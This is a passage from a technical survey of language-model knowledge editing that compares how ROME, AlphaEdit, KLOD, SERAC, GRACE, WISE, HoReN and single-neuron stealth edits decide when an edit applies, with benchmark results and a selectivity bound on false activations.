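In a GPT-style model, each position draws only on earlier positions. If the relation comes after the subject, as in "The Space Needle is in the city of", the key at "Needle" is the same whatever follows, so the match is as strong for a question about the Space Needle's height as for one about its location. A relation that comes before the subject can affect the key, but ROME averages over many preceding texts to make k\* insensitive to them. The choice of v\* therefore has to provide most of the protection for the subject's other facts, and the only safeguard in that choice is the penalty tied to "[subject] is a".

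*Precise Localization of Memories* tested such questions with a benchmark in which more than 99% of the locality questions keep the subject and change the relation. In one of its examples, an edit changes the next host city of the Olympic Games from Tokyo to Los Angeles, and models edited with earlier methods then also name Los Angeles as the previous host. On GPT-J, the top answer to the benchmark's relation-specificity questions stayed the same in 37.4% of cases after a ROME edit and in 53.2% after a MEMIT edit. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts contain no such questions, so an edit can score well on them despite this much leakage.

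The paper's own method, FiNE, selects individual units by how much they contribute to the old answer at the last token of the prompt, where the model has processed the whole question. It preserved 84.2% of the answers, and its edits carried over to other names for the subject more often than ROME's (90.6% against 74.1%). But it made the generated text more repetitive, lowering the fluency score from 612 to 546, while ROME lowered it to 600.

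The edit also fails to activate in some cases where it should, because it depends on the subject's name. Meng and colleagues note that "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. In the reversed sentence, the model has to produce the subject before its key can appear.

### Collisions between similar keys

Different subjects can also have similar keys. ROME reads the key at the subject's last token, which is the same for "Pierre Curie" and "Marie Curie", so their keys differ only through the influence of the preceding tokens. Whether an edit to one also affects the other depends on how well the model has distinguished them by the edited layer. CounterFact's neighbours are selected for sharing the old answer rather than for having similar keys, so its scores are a poor measure of this problem.

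A collision can also undo an earlier edit. If an engineer edits a subject with the key (0, 1) and then one with the key (1, 1), using the covariance from the table above, the output for the first subject will include 0.8 of the second edit's shift. That may be enough to replace the answer set by the first edit. ROME's covariance comes from ordinary text and gives no special weight to earlier edits. The version of MEMIT for successive edits adds the keys of earlier edits to the covariance, which penalizes shifts along those directions more heavily and so reduces the interference.

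### AlphaEdit removes the shift along common directions

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tried to make an edit's effect on existing knowledge exactly zero. The method collects the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and looks for directions in which none of these keys has any component. A projection matrix P keeps those directions and removes the others. An update projected with P adds nothing to the output for any of the collected keys.

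For a single edit, their formula simplifies to a match strength of

m_P(k) = (k\*ᵀPk) / (1 + k\*ᵀPk\*)

The 1 in the denominator comes from a penalty on the size of the update. Because of it, even the trigger receives slightly less than the full shift when k\*ᵀPk\* is large. The gate is still graded, but it is now fully off for every key that P maps to zero.

Keys outside the protected set can receive a larger shift than under ROME. Suppose that in the two-entry example the collected keys all lie along the first direction, so that P = diag(0, 1). The key (2, 0), which received 0.4 of ROME's shift, now receives none. But (0, 1) receives as much as the trigger (1, 1), because the projection removes the only entry in which they differ. The key (4, −1), which ROME did not shift, receives a shift of the same size in the opposite direction.

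The protection is also approximate in practice. Real keys have at least a small component in nearly every direction, so Fang and colleagues treat a direction as empty if its eigenvalue, which measures how much the collected keys extend along it, is below 0.01. No projection of this kind can separate two questions that produce the same key, so an edit can still change other facts about the edited subject.

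Fang and colleagues made 2,000 successive edits to Llama 3, a model with 8 billion parameters, and scored the result on CounterFact.

| Method | Edited prompts | Rephrased prompts | Neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9% | 10.6% | 89.5% |
| ROME | 64.4% | 61.4% | 49.4% |
| MEMIT | 65.7% | 64.7% | 51.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9% | 94.2% | 67.9% |

The neighbourhood score compares only two answers, so a model choosing between them at random would score about 50%. ROME and MEMIT had fallen to that level, an example of the collapse after many edits that a later section examines. AlphaEdit did much better but still lost more than 21 points. Its proof that preserved knowledge stays intact covers only the collected keys under an exact projection, and the neighbourhood prompts may produce keys that the projection does not remove.

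### KLOD limits how hard the edit pushes

AlphaEdit changes which inputs receive the shift. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, August 2026) changes what the edit does to the output and leaves the gate unchanged. It fine-tunes the same kind of matrix that ROME edits, in a single layer. A plain gradient step adds multiples of the training examples' keys to the matrix, so, as in ROME, its effect on another input depends on dot products between keys and has no off state.

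Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of the new answer towards 1, and it may do so by pushing the scores of other tokens up and down in any pattern. KLOD's training objective has three parts:

- It raises the probability p of each token in the new answer only until it reaches a target α, which is 0.85 in the main experiments. The loss is max(0, log(α/(1 − α)) − log(p/(1 − p))), which is zero once p reaches α.
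- At those tokens, it keeps the relative probabilities of all other tokens close to their values before the edit.
- At earlier positions in the prompt, it keeps the whole probability distribution close to what it was.

Jeong and colleagues inserted 3,000 CounterFact statements into instruction-tuned Llama 3. LocFT-BF and OVERTONE are recent fine-tuning methods without KLOD's two preservation terms. "Thresholded loss" is a variant of KLOD that keeps those terms but uses the usual training loss, cut off once the answer is likely enough.

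| Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 15.4% | 3.7% | 1.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 80.3% | 59.4% | 15.8% |
| LocFT-BF | 99.8% | 55.8% | 1.9% |
| OVERTONE | 99.8% | 58.1% | 1.8% |
| Thresholded loss | 99.8% | 46.2% | 37.5% |
| KLOD | 99.7% | 47.4% | 44.8% |

Locality here is the share of predictions on unrelated prompts that the edits left unchanged. This is a harder test than checking which of two answers is more probable, which helps explain why AlphaEdit scores 15.8% here and 67.9% in its own paper. The model version and the number of edits also differ between the two results.

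KLOD's lead in locality over LocFT-BF and OVERTONE comes with lower generalisation, but the comparison with the thresholded loss suggests that weaker editing doesn't fully explain the lead. Jeong and colleagues adjusted the preservation terms of the thresholded-loss variant until its generalisation was as close as possible to KLOD's, and KLOD still had 7.3 points more locality. They attribute the gap to KLOD applying the target to each token separately and pushing steadily until that token reaches it. The usual loss averages over the whole answer and weakens as the probability rises.

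That comparison tests only the form of the target, since both versions preserve the other probabilities. Most of the gain over ordinary fine-tuning comes from preserving them. Locality was 2.0% with neither preservation term and 9.2% without the term for other tokens at the answer positions.

With those terms in place, raising α from 0.85 to almost 1 still increased generalisation to 62.4% and reduced locality to 19.5%. This fits the earlier account of margins, in which a stronger edit can flip other answers at a weaker match. Even at that setting, KLOD scored higher than LocFT-BF, OVERTONE and AlphaEdit on both measures, which is the better evidence that its advantage does not come from weaker edits.

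The trade-off also varies between models and tests. On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, KLOD reached 68.1% generalisation but only 29.5% locality on CounterFact. On zsRE questions with Llama 3, its locality was 86.5%, compared with 51.2% for LocFT-BF, but its generalisation was 2.4 points lower. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that KLOD reduces the damage without eliminating it. On CounterFact, more than half of the predictions on unrelated prompts still changed.

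### ROME and fine-tuning in small controlled models

Nobody has a full list of the facts that a model trained on ordinary text has learned, or of the links between them. Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) avoided this problem in *Behemoth* by training models with 31 million parameters entirely on artificial facts. In the basic version, 120,000 subjects each have six relations, and each relation takes one of 400 random objects. The model learned about 95% of these 720,000 facts.

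When Iofinova and Alistarh changed a single fact, ROME failed in about 5% of cases. Fine-tuning succeeded and kept accuracy on the other facts high, even with the update restricted to rank 32. The fine-tuning data included examples of facts that should not change, whereas ROME protects old facts only through the covariance of keys. The comparison therefore favours fine-tuning when an engineer can supply such examples, which is easier with artificial facts than with the unknown contents of a large model. Accuracy over so many facts could also hide a few collisions between similar subjects.

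The best layer also depended on the method. ROME worked best in the first layer, which agreed with causal tracing. This agreement is less surprising given that both ROME and causal tracing intervene on the subject's token. Fine-tuning the last layers made the edit as well as fine-tuning the first layer did and preserved other facts better, which causal tracing did not indicate.

In a second version, one relation completely determined another, so editing the first should have changed both. ROME changed the first relation every time and the second in 90% of cases. This spread to another fact about the same subject was correct here, but it counts as leakage when the facts are independent. ROME cannot distinguish the two situations because the subject's key is the same in both.

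A third version contained chains of facts, such as where a person works, where the company is, and where the person therefore lives. Changing a person's employer almost never changed their town, regardless of the editing method. The models could hold only about 80,000 subjects in this version, far fewer than if they had inferred the town from the employer, so they had apparently stored the town as a separate fact.

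## GRACE and SERAC, stored edits with a switching threshold

ROME and its successors write each edit into weights that the model uses for all text. Other editors leave the original weights alone, keep the edits in a separate store, and check that store on every input. If nothing in the store matches, the original model's output is unchanged. Locality therefore depends almost entirely on the gate, which decides whether an input matches a stored edit.

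### SERAC, a gate that reads the text

Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, introduced SERAC, which adds three parts to a frozen language model:

- The memory holds the edits as plain text, such as "Where does Messi play? Paris Saint-Germain".
- The scope classifier, a small language model, estimates the probability that a new input falls within the scope of each stored edit.
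- The counterfactual model, also small, replaces the original model when an edit applies. It receives the input together with the edit.

SERAC finds the stored edit with the highest probability of matching the input and switches to the counterfactual model if that probability is at least 0.5. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with the Messi edit. "Is Messi at Barça?" matches it, so the counterfactual model receives the edit and the question and answers "No". "Why is the sky blue?" matches no stored edit, so the original model answers "Rayleigh scattering". A lookup table that repeated the stored answer would not have answered the first question, so SERAC needs a second model.

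The classifier comes in two versions. The one that needs less compute turns the edit and the input into separate vectors and calculates the probability that the input is in scope as e^(−d²), where d is the distance between the vectors. This probability equals 0.5 at a distance of about 0.83, so every edit has the same fixed radius, and training has to arrange the vectors to fit it. The other version needs more compute but processes the edit and the input together, so it can compare their details directly. Both versions learn from edits paired with inputs that lie inside or outside their scope.

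The tests stored ten edits at a time. In the harder question-answering test, the in-scope inputs included facts that follow from the edit, and the out-of-scope inputs included near misses drawn from the questions most similar to it. For an edit about the class of the ship USS Lawrence, one near miss asked about the USS Sumner. SERAC answered 91.3% of in-scope questions correctly and changed 2.8% of out-of-scope answers. A lookup table that returned the stored answer whenever two hidden states were close enough answered 51.5% correctly and changed 13.2%. A third test used claims and evidence from Wikipedia to update a fact-checking model.

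Because SERAC's gate is a separate component, Mitchell and colleagues could measure its errors directly.

| Input | Error of the gate | Harder questions | Fact-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| In scope, easy | Missed activation | 1.5% | 9.1% (easy and hard together) |
| In scope, hard | Missed activation | 14.5% | 9.1% (easy and hard together) |
| Out of scope, random | False activation | 0.4% | 0.7% |
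| Out of scope, near miss | False activation | 3.3% | 29.4% |

In the fact-checking test, the false activation rate was 29.4% on near misses but below 1% on random claims, so testing only random claims would have hidden most of the problem. Some of the near misses may be mislabelled. In one example, the edit states that fewer than half of the 16 teams in American football's AFC reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018. The near miss makes the same claim for 1995 to 2017, which follows from the edit, so a classifier that matched the two would arguably be right.

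Other near misses differ only in a number. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that separate vectors may hardly distinguish a report of 105,000 coronavirus deaths from one of 111,000. Reading the two texts together reduced the share of changed out-of-scope answers in fact-checking from 24.7% to 7.4%. In the harder question-answering test, the counterfactual model answered only 4.2% of near misses correctly, so it would have given a wrong answer to almost every input that the gate sent to it by mistake.

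### GRACE, a radius around each key

SERAC needs a large set of example edits to train its classifier and counterfactual model. Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *Aging with GRACE*, designed a method that needs only the errors themselves, each with its correct answer. GRACE attaches a store to one layer of the model. Each entry has three parts:

- The key k_i is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model made the error.
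- The value v_i is a vector that replaces the layer's output. GRACE finds it by gradient descent, adjusting the vector until the model gives the right answer.
- The radius ε_i sets how close a new hidden state must be to count as a match.

For a hidden state h, GRACE finds the nearest key and applies

output = v_i if ‖h − k_i‖ < ε_i, and otherwise the layer's original output

Each edit therefore applies only within a ball of hidden states (a single detector neuron can define an equivalent region, as the next section explains). In GPT-style models, GRACE replaces the output only at the last token of the prompt.

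New keys start with a radius ε_init, which the engineer chooses. When a new edit arrives at distance d from the nearest key, GRACE follows one of three rules:

1. Add. If d is greater than ε_i + ε_init, the two balls would not overlap, so GRACE stores a new key with radius ε_init.
2. Enlarge. If the balls would overlap and the nearest key already gives the right answer, GRACE adds ε_init to that key's radius, which is enough to cover the new edit. It stores no new key.
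3. Split. If the balls would overlap but the answers differ, GRACE stores a new key and sets both radii to d/2, so that the balls only touch.

These rules can undo an earlier edit. Suppose hidden states lie on a line, ε_init is 1, and the first key is at 0. A second edit with the same answer arrives at 1.8, so GRACE enlarges the first key's radius to 2. A third edit with a different answer arrives at 2.4, so GRACE separates the first and third keys by giving each a radius of 1.2. The second edit has no key of its own, and 1.8 now lies inside the third edit's ball, so the model will give the second edit's input the third edit's answer.

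### The trade-off between radius and paraphrase

The radius determines which of the gate's two errors is more common. For example, suppose an edit has a key for the question "Who is the prime minister of the UK?" and eight other questions lie at the following invented distances from that key.

| Question | In scope? | Distance from key |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the PM of the UK? | Yes | 0.4 |
| Name Britain's current prime minister. | Yes | 0.9 |
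| Who is the UK deputy PM? | No | 1.2 |
| Who heads the British government? | Yes | 1.6 |
| Who is the prime minister of Canada? | No | 2.1 |
| Which politician lives at 10 Downing Street? | Yes | 2.5 |
| Where did Boris Johnson go to university? | No | 3.2 |
| Why is the sky blue? | No | 4.0 |

Widening the radius reduces missed activations but adds false ones.

| Radius | Missed activations (of 4) | False activations (of 4) |
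|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

No radius gets all eight right, because the question about the deputy lies closer to the key than two of the paraphrases do. Separating that question from the paraphrases would require a different distance measure or a layer that represents the questions differently.

### What the tests of GRACE found

Hartvigsen and colleagues edited three models, correcting each error as it appeared. The last two columns give scores before and after all the edits. For the biographies, the score is perplexity, a measure of prediction error, so lower is better.

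| Task and model | Edits | Keys stored | Original test data | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions, T5 | 1,000 | 137 | 0.72 → 0.69 | 0.31 → 0.96 |
| Topics of court rulings, BERT | 381 | 252 | 0.99 → 0.81 | 0.55 → 0.82 |
| Biographies, GPT-2 XL | 1,392 | 1,341 | 15.98 → 15.84 | 132.7 → 7.14 |

GRACE had the best balance of the two scores among the methods compared, but the results on court rulings show that a gated store does not guarantee locality. Accuracy on the original test rulings fell by 18 points. The rules for assigning topics had changed over the decades, so similar rulings could need different answers.

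The 1,000 factual edits consisted of 200 questions in five wordings each, so the table doesn't show how GRACE handles unseen wordings. A separate experiment held back half of the wordings. A larger starting radius covered more of the held-back wordings but did more damage on the original test data, as expected from the example above. Even with a small starting radius of 0.1, about 60% of the held-back wordings eventually fell inside a ball, but the store grew to 547 keys. Middle layers placed rephrasings closer together than a late layer did, and at the late layer small radii did not generalise at all.

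GRACE generalised much worse in later tests on larger models, where its edits mostly worked only for the exact wording of the edited question. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, ran GRACE on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 with questions from zsRE. Locality stayed at 100%, but generalisation was 36% after one edit, 15% after 100 and 8% after 1,000. *HoReN* repeated the test on newer models and found generalisation between 1% and 6%, again with a locality of 100%.

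Differences in testing probably explain part of the gap between the early and later results. Hartvigsen and colleagues gave GRACE several wordings of each question, and each extra wording could enlarge a ball or add another. The later tests gave it only one wording per question. *HoReN* also used the same starting radius of 1 for every model. With locality at 100% and generalisation near zero, that radius was almost certainly too small. A larger one might have covered more rephrasings but reduced locality somewhat.

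### WISE routes between two copies of a matrix

Wang and colleagues argued that GRACE fails on rephrasings because its entries memorise individual prompts. Their method, WISE, stores edits in weights instead. It copies the matrix W_out of one late feed-forward block and trains only the copy, W′. For each input, a gate selects which of the two matrices the model uses.

The gate computes how much the choice would matter. With k as the vector of unit activations, as in ROME, the match strength is

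Δ(k) = ‖W′k − W_out k‖

If W′ differed from W_out by a single ROME edit, the WISE score would be the absolute value of ROME's match strength multiplied by the length of the full shift. WISE thus applies a threshold to the quantity that determines how far a ROME edit moves the output. During training, a penalty pushes the scores of edited prompts above a set value and the scores of unrelated prompts below a second, lower value. The threshold is the lowest score among the edited prompts, so one edit with a low score makes the gate easier to pass for every input.

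To limit collisions, WISE divides the edits into groups, trains each group on a different random subset of the copy's entries, and merges the results. After 1,000 edits on Llama 2, WISE scored 77% on reliability, 72% on generalisation and 100% on locality, whereas GRACE scored 93%, 8% and 100%. WISE worked on far more rephrasings but lost more of the edits themselves. Its threshold comes from the edited prompts, so nearly all of them should pass the gate. Interference between edits in the shared copy therefore probably explains most of the loss.

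### HoReN compares directions

HoReN, published in 2026, returns to GRACE's design of one entry per edit but changes how the gate measures a match. GRACE's Euclidean distance depends on both the length and the direction of the hidden states. According to *HoReN*, the direction identifies the fact, while the length mostly reflects how strongly a particular prompt activates the layer. The method therefore scales every key and query to length 1 and compares them by cosine similarity.

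It also builds its keys from more of the prompt, averaging the hidden states of the last 60% of the tokens. In tests on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with 1,000 edits, averaging 30% or less gave generalisation of only 47% to 67%. Averaging 80% or more lowered locality to between 74% and 84%, because the average then included opening words that many unrelated prompts share.

Before comparing the query q with the threshold, HoReN moves it slightly towards the keys it most resembles. The idea comes from Hopfield networks, a model of memory in which a distorted pattern drifts towards the nearest stored one. The method gives each key k_i a weight p_i proportional to e^(20 q·k_i), so a key with a cosine of 0.8 counts about 400 times as much as one with a cosine of 0.5. It then computes

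r = normalise(Σ_i p_i k_i)

q′ = normalise(0.9q + 0.1r)

The edit whose key has the highest cosine with the updated query q′ switches on if that cosine exceeds the threshold, which is 0.85 for Llama 3.1. If one key dominates the weights, the step raises a cosine of 0.80 with that key to 0.835 and a cosine of 0.82 to 0.852, so only the second query would activate the edit. An unrelated query resembles many keys about equally, so the step pulls it towards their average rather than towards any one key.

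| Gate (Llama 3.1, 1,000 edits) | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 100% | 7% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity | 100% | 33% | 100% |
| Cosine similarity and one step | 99% | 93% | 99% |

The last gain is surprisingly large for so small a step. The formula can turn a query by at most 6.4 degrees, so it cannot bring a prompt over the threshold if the prompt's cosine to every key is below about 0.79. Most of the rephrasings it did bring over must therefore have been just short of the threshold already. The comparison used the same threshold with and without the step, so a slightly lower threshold alone might have produced much of the gain.

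Repeating the step lowered locality from about 95% with two steps to about 60% with four and about 7% with eight or more, as unrelated queries also drifted into the stored edits.

### Results as the store grows

*HoReN* reports the longest series of edits for a method of this kind, with 50,000 zsRE edits applied one after another to Llama 3.1.

| Edits | Method | Reliability | Generalisation | Locality |
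|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | GRACE | 99% | 5% | 100% |
| 1,000 | WISE | 62% | 59% | 99% |
| 1,000 | HoReN | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| 10,000 | GRACE | 99% | 6% | 100% |
| 10,000 | WISE | 37% | 36% | 98% |
| 10,000 | HoReN | 99% | 92% | 96% |
| 50,000 | HoReN | over 99% | over 91% | 89% |

HoReN's locality declines because every new key is another one that an unrelated prompt might match. It fell 11 points over 50,000 edits, so each stored edit changed only about two tokens per million on average. These changes add up, so a threshold that is strict enough for 1,000 edits may be too loose for 50,000.

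The results varied between models. On the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, generalisation was only 66% after 10,000 edits. *HoReN* attributes this to the model's architecture, which required placing the store at an attention layer instead of a feed-forward block.

The choice of unrelated prompts made a larger difference. The locality questions in zsRE are unrelated to the edits, whereas those in another benchmark, WikiBigEdit, share subjects and relations with them. On the same model, with the same threshold and 1,000 edits, HoReN's locality was 99% on zsRE and 65% on WikiBigEdit. AlphaEdit's was only 19% on WikiBigEdit, but HoReN's gate is still imprecise, since it let about a third of the output tokens change on near misses. *HoReN* suggests that WikiBigEdit's more complex sentences add noise to the keys.

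### A gate learned for each token

In HoReN the engineer chooses the measure of similarity and the threshold. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal Representation Editing*, instead trained a small network to make the decision at every token. From the hidden state h it computes a score s between 0 and 1, and the edit acts only where s exceeds a threshold τ:

h′ = h + g·v(h), where g = 1 if s > τ and g = 0 otherwise

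The function v is a second small network, shared by all edits, that computes the change from the hidden state. An on-off gate gives no gradient, so training passes the gradient through as if there were no cut-off. The training labels are 1 for tokens of an edited subject's name and 0 for all other tokens, including all those in a set of unrelated texts.

The "orthogonal" part addresses interference between edits that share a sentence pattern. When Yu and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 100 unrelated facts, 86% of the edits succeeded. With 100 facts of the form "The capital of [country] is [city]", half in French and half in Chinese, only 56% did. Their method finds the directions along which hidden states of similarly worded sentences vary most and removes them from each edit.

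After 2,000 CounterFact edits on Llama 3 with Yu and colleagues' method, the model ranked the new answer above the true one on 98.7% of edited prompts and 92.2% of rephrasings. On neighbouring subjects, it ranked the true answer higher in 83.1% of cases, compared with 67.3% for AlphaEdit and 88.3% for MEMIT, though MEMIT's edits carried over to only 69.6% of rephrasings. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method protects unrelated facts less well than some weight edits do, because it relies on soft constraints.

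A closed gate leaves the model's output unchanged. Fang and colleagues measured 89.5% for unedited Llama 3 on this kind of test, so the learned gate probably opened on a noticeable share of neighbouring subjects, even though it was trained to stay closed on unrelated text. Because its training labels are based on the subject's name, it should also open on questions about the subject's other facts, as ROME's gate does.

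### Setting the threshold for unfamiliar text

HoReN's thresholds are 0.80 to 0.85 for models derived from Llama, 0.55 to 0.60 for those derived from Qwen, and 0.80 for GPT-OSS. A cosine similarity of 0.7 therefore counts as a match on Qwen but not on Llama. *HoReN* attributes the difference to how each family spreads its hidden states. Versions retrained for reasoning kept thresholds within their family's range. As with the switching radii that Zhu and colleagues tested, a threshold that suits one model may not suit another.

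SERAC avoids this problem because its classifier takes the text as input, not the base model's hidden states. The same editor worked almost equally well on T5 models of different sizes. However, setting SERAC's threshold does not guarantee a particular error rate. At a threshold of 0.5, false activations on near misses were about nine times as common in fact-checking as in question answering, even though each task had its own trained classifier.

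How well a threshold separates two groups of inputs depends on how well the examples used to choose it represent those groups. For a new model, *HoReN* recommends starting with the usual value for its model family and, if necessary, trying four values on 30 edits. Each edit in the benchmark comes with one unrelated question, and with 30 such questions, a false activation rate of 1% would go unnoticed 74% of the time. The questions are also short and similar in form, unlike much of the text a deployed model receives.

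Long prompts are particularly difficult for keys that average over tokens. If a 12-token question came at the end of a 200-token conversation, HoReN would average the last 120 tokens, and the question would make up only a tenth of them. The query might then lie too far from the stored question's key to activate it. It might also resemble other conversations with the same instructions or formatting, much as long averages did in the tests of token pooling. None of the experiments described here measured this directly.

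To know the false activation rate, an engineer would have to measure match strengths on text from the intended use, including near misses, and measure them again as the store grows. As a next step, *HoReN* suggests thresholds that adapt to the query or to the region of hidden states.

Storing each edit as a separate entry makes errors easier to trace after deployment. Every activation in SERAC, GRACE or HoReN comes from a particular entry, so an operator can log which edit acted on which prompt and delete any edit that causes trouble. Missed activations leave no record, because the model just gives its old answer.

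## Stealth edits, a single neuron that detects one prompt

GRACE and SERAC need extra code that searches a store of edits on every input. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, showed that a single neuron in an ordinary feed-forward block can make an edit without this code. The neuron's row of W_in detects a faulty prompt, and its column of W_out supplies the correction. Oskin also wrote an association into a single unit, but Sutton and colleagues proved an upper bound on how often such a detector responds to other prompts. They call this a stealth edit because it is meant to leave all other responses unchanged.

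### Installing the neuron

In one example, GPT-J completed "The language of X-Faktor was" with "created by the team of the same name". After the edit, it wrote "Hungarian, but the music was in English". This kind of edit takes four steps.

1. Run the faulty prompt and record the hidden state that enters the chosen block at the last token. Scaled to length 1, this is the key vector k.
2. Choose a neuron to overwrite. The method takes the row of W_in whose entries have the smallest total absolute value, since the model probably depends on it least.
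3. Replace that row with a detector for k.
4. Use gradient descent to find an output column that makes the model give the corrected answer. A penalty keeps the column from growing too long.

The detector itself needs no training, because a formula gives its weights. The models normalise each hidden state before it enters the block, which fixes its length. Once the learned scaling factors are undone, every hidden state h lies on a sphere of radius 1. The detector computes

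f(h) = α((h − k) · (k − c) + θ)

where c is an adjustable centre. With c at zero, this simplifies to

f(h) = α(cos(h, k) − 1 + θ)

Sutton and colleagues set θ to 0.005 and α to 10,000. The activation function then suppresses negative responses.

| Cosine of h and k | Distance between h and k | Detector response f | Share of the full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 0.999 | 0.045 | 40 | 80% |
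| 0.9975 | 0.071 | 25 | 50% |
| 0.995 | 0.1 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 0.141 | −50 | 0% |
| 0.9 | 0.447 | −950 | 0% |

The threshold is a cosine of 0.995, or an angle of 5.7 degrees. Above that cosine, the correction grows linearly, reaching full size at an exact match. The gate is therefore graded like ROME's, but only within a very small range, and it is off everywhere else. The value of θ sets the threshold, while α sets only how steeply the response rises.

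The last column of the table assumes a ReLU activation. GPT-J, Llama 3 and Mamba use smooth functions that dip slightly below zero for small negative inputs. Oskin had to add a second part to deal with this kind of leak, but here the large α keeps it small relative to the full response of 50. SiLU, the function in Llama 3, never falls below about −0.28, which is roughly half a percent of that response. Once the cosine falls to 0.994, the leak is negligible.

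### The same test as GRACE

On a sphere of radius 1, cosine and distance are interchangeable:

‖h − k‖² = 2 − 2 cos(h, k)

A cosine of 0.995 gives a squared distance of 0.01, so the neuron activates when h is less than 0.1 from k. In general, the radius is √(2θ). GRACE applies the same distance test to its stored keys, and a radius of 0.1 would select exactly the same inputs if it measured distances between normalised hidden states. The effects inside the ball differ, because GRACE replaces the layer's output at full strength everywhere in it. *SCAN* (2026) describes both weight edits and distance-triggered edits as vectors added to the hidden state. The detector neuron is both kinds of edit, because it changes the weights but adds nothing outside a small ball.

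The constant −1 + θ in the formula requires a bias, a fixed number that the block adds to the dot product. GPT-J's feed-forward blocks have biases, but Llama 3's feed-forward blocks and the corresponding blocks in Mamba do not. For the models without biases, Sutton and colleagues find a direction along which ordinary hidden states all have almost the same component, and use that component in place of the constant. The threshold therefore varies a little between prompts. If a prompt's component along this direction is 1% smaller than the trigger's, its threshold falls from 0.995 to about 0.985. Sutton and colleagues found little variation in practice, but their proof assumes an exact constant.

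### Intrinsic dimension

How often other prompts activate the neuron depends on how widely a model spreads its hidden states. Sutton and colleagues measure this with the separability-based intrinsic dimension. For two samples x and y drawn independently from a distribution D, it is

n(D, δ) = −1 − log₂ P((x − y) · y ≥ δ)

For vectors of length 1, (x − y) · y equals cos(x, y) − 1, so P is the probability that two random samples have a cosine of at least 1 + δ. If every pair is that close, n is −1, its lowest possible value. Each time P halves, n rises by 1. The constants make n equal to d when δ is zero and the samples are spread evenly through a d-dimensional ball.

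The intrinsic dimension can be far lower than the number of entries in the vectors. GPT-J's hidden states have 4,096 entries, but in one of its middle layers the intrinsic dimension of Wikipedia text was 16.7, even after a step that spreads the hidden states out.

### The selectivity theorem

Suppose an engineer installs a detector for a fixed trigger, with c at zero, and prompts then arrive from a distribution whose hidden states follow D. The theorem states that

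P(a prompt activates the detector) ≤ 2^(−(1 + n)/2), with n = n(D, 2θ(θ − 2))

At θ = 0.005, δ is −0.01995, so n depends on how often two random prompts have a cosine of at least 0.98005. The proof uses the fact that all hidden states that activate the detector lie on the sphere within 5.7 degrees of k. Any two of them are at most 11.5 degrees apart, so their cosine is at least 0.98005.

Let q be the probability that a random prompt activates the detector. Two independent prompts both activate it with probability q². Any two prompts that activate it form a close pair, so q² is at most the probability of a close pair, which is 2^(−(1 + n)) by definition. Taking the square root gives the theorem.

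| Intrinsic dimension n | Chance that two random prompts are close | Upper limit on false activations |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 1 in 2,048 | 2.2% |
| 20 | 1 in 2.1 million | 0.07% |
| 30 | 1 in 2.1 billion | 0.002% |

The limit holds for any trigger, including one in a crowded part of the space. Suppose 1% of all prompts follow the same template and have hidden states in a single cap. The probability that two random prompts both come from this group is 1 in 10,000, so n can be no higher than about 12.3, and the limit is at least 1%. A detector placed in the middle of the group would activate on 1% of prompts, which is within the limit.

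However, the theorem only limits how often the edit activates on prompts drawn from a stated distribution, so the edit may still activate on prompts very similar to the intended one. If one prompt in a million asks about the UK's deputy prime minister, an edit about the prime minister could activate on every such question without exceeding a limit of 0.07%. The limit also depends on the distribution. A value of n estimated on Wikipedia text may be too high for a customer-service system whose users all ask similar questions.

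The limit applies to one neuron at one position in a text. With n = 20, the theorem allows a false activation in up to 69% of 1,000-token texts, and 10,000 detectors could together produce as many as seven false activations per position. The per-position limit for one neuron falls to 1 in 10,000, the rate needed in the earlier example of a rare trigger, when n is about 25.6.

### Single edits at different depths

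Sutton and colleagues tested the method on GPT-J, Llama 3 and Mamba, a 1.4-billion-parameter model that carries a running state through the text instead of using attention. They took faulty prompts, meaning those where the model's answer differed from the dataset's, from zsRE and a version of CounterFact. They installed 1,000 edits from each dataset one at a time, at every fourth layer. An edit succeeded if the first new token was right and the corrected answer appeared in the generated text.

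In the middle and later layers, almost no other prompt from the same dataset activated a detector. Early layers did worse. Their intrinsic dimension was low, so the theorem gave weak limits, and it was harder to use gradient descent to produce an output column that gave the right answer. The edits worked best about halfway through the network, where the intrinsic dimension was highest.

Sutton and colleagues also tested 1,000 detectors on Pile-10k, a varied collection of documents unrelated to the edits. The average false activation rate was zero on Llama 3 (9,710 prompts) and GPT-J (8,640 prompts), and 0.016% on Mamba (10,000 prompts). The Llama 3 test, which covered nearly ten million detector-prompt pairs, is much stronger evidence of selectivity than the theorem's limit, though a random collection of documents probably contains few prompts that closely resemble the triggers.

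### Damage from the overwritten neuron

An in-place edit also removes whatever the old neuron did. To separate this loss from the effect of the edit, Sutton and colleagues compared edited models with models in which they had only set the same neuron to zero. They had the original model continue a prompt up to 50 tokens, then divided the edited model's perplexity on that text by the original's, so a ratio of 1 means no change. In later layers, removing the old neuron caused most of the small increase in this ratio. In Mamba's early layers, the edit itself seemed to be responsible.

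Standard benchmarks also showed little damage to GPT-J. On a short version of ARC, a set of science questions, accuracy fell from 48.90% to 48.44% in all three edited models tested, and by the same amount when the neuron was only set to zero. Perplexity on Pile-10k was identical to four decimal places in all the models. The other benchmarks showed almost no change, but two of them could hardly have revealed any damage because the unedited GPT-J scored only 12.6% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult knowledge test, and 3% on a set of mathematics problems.

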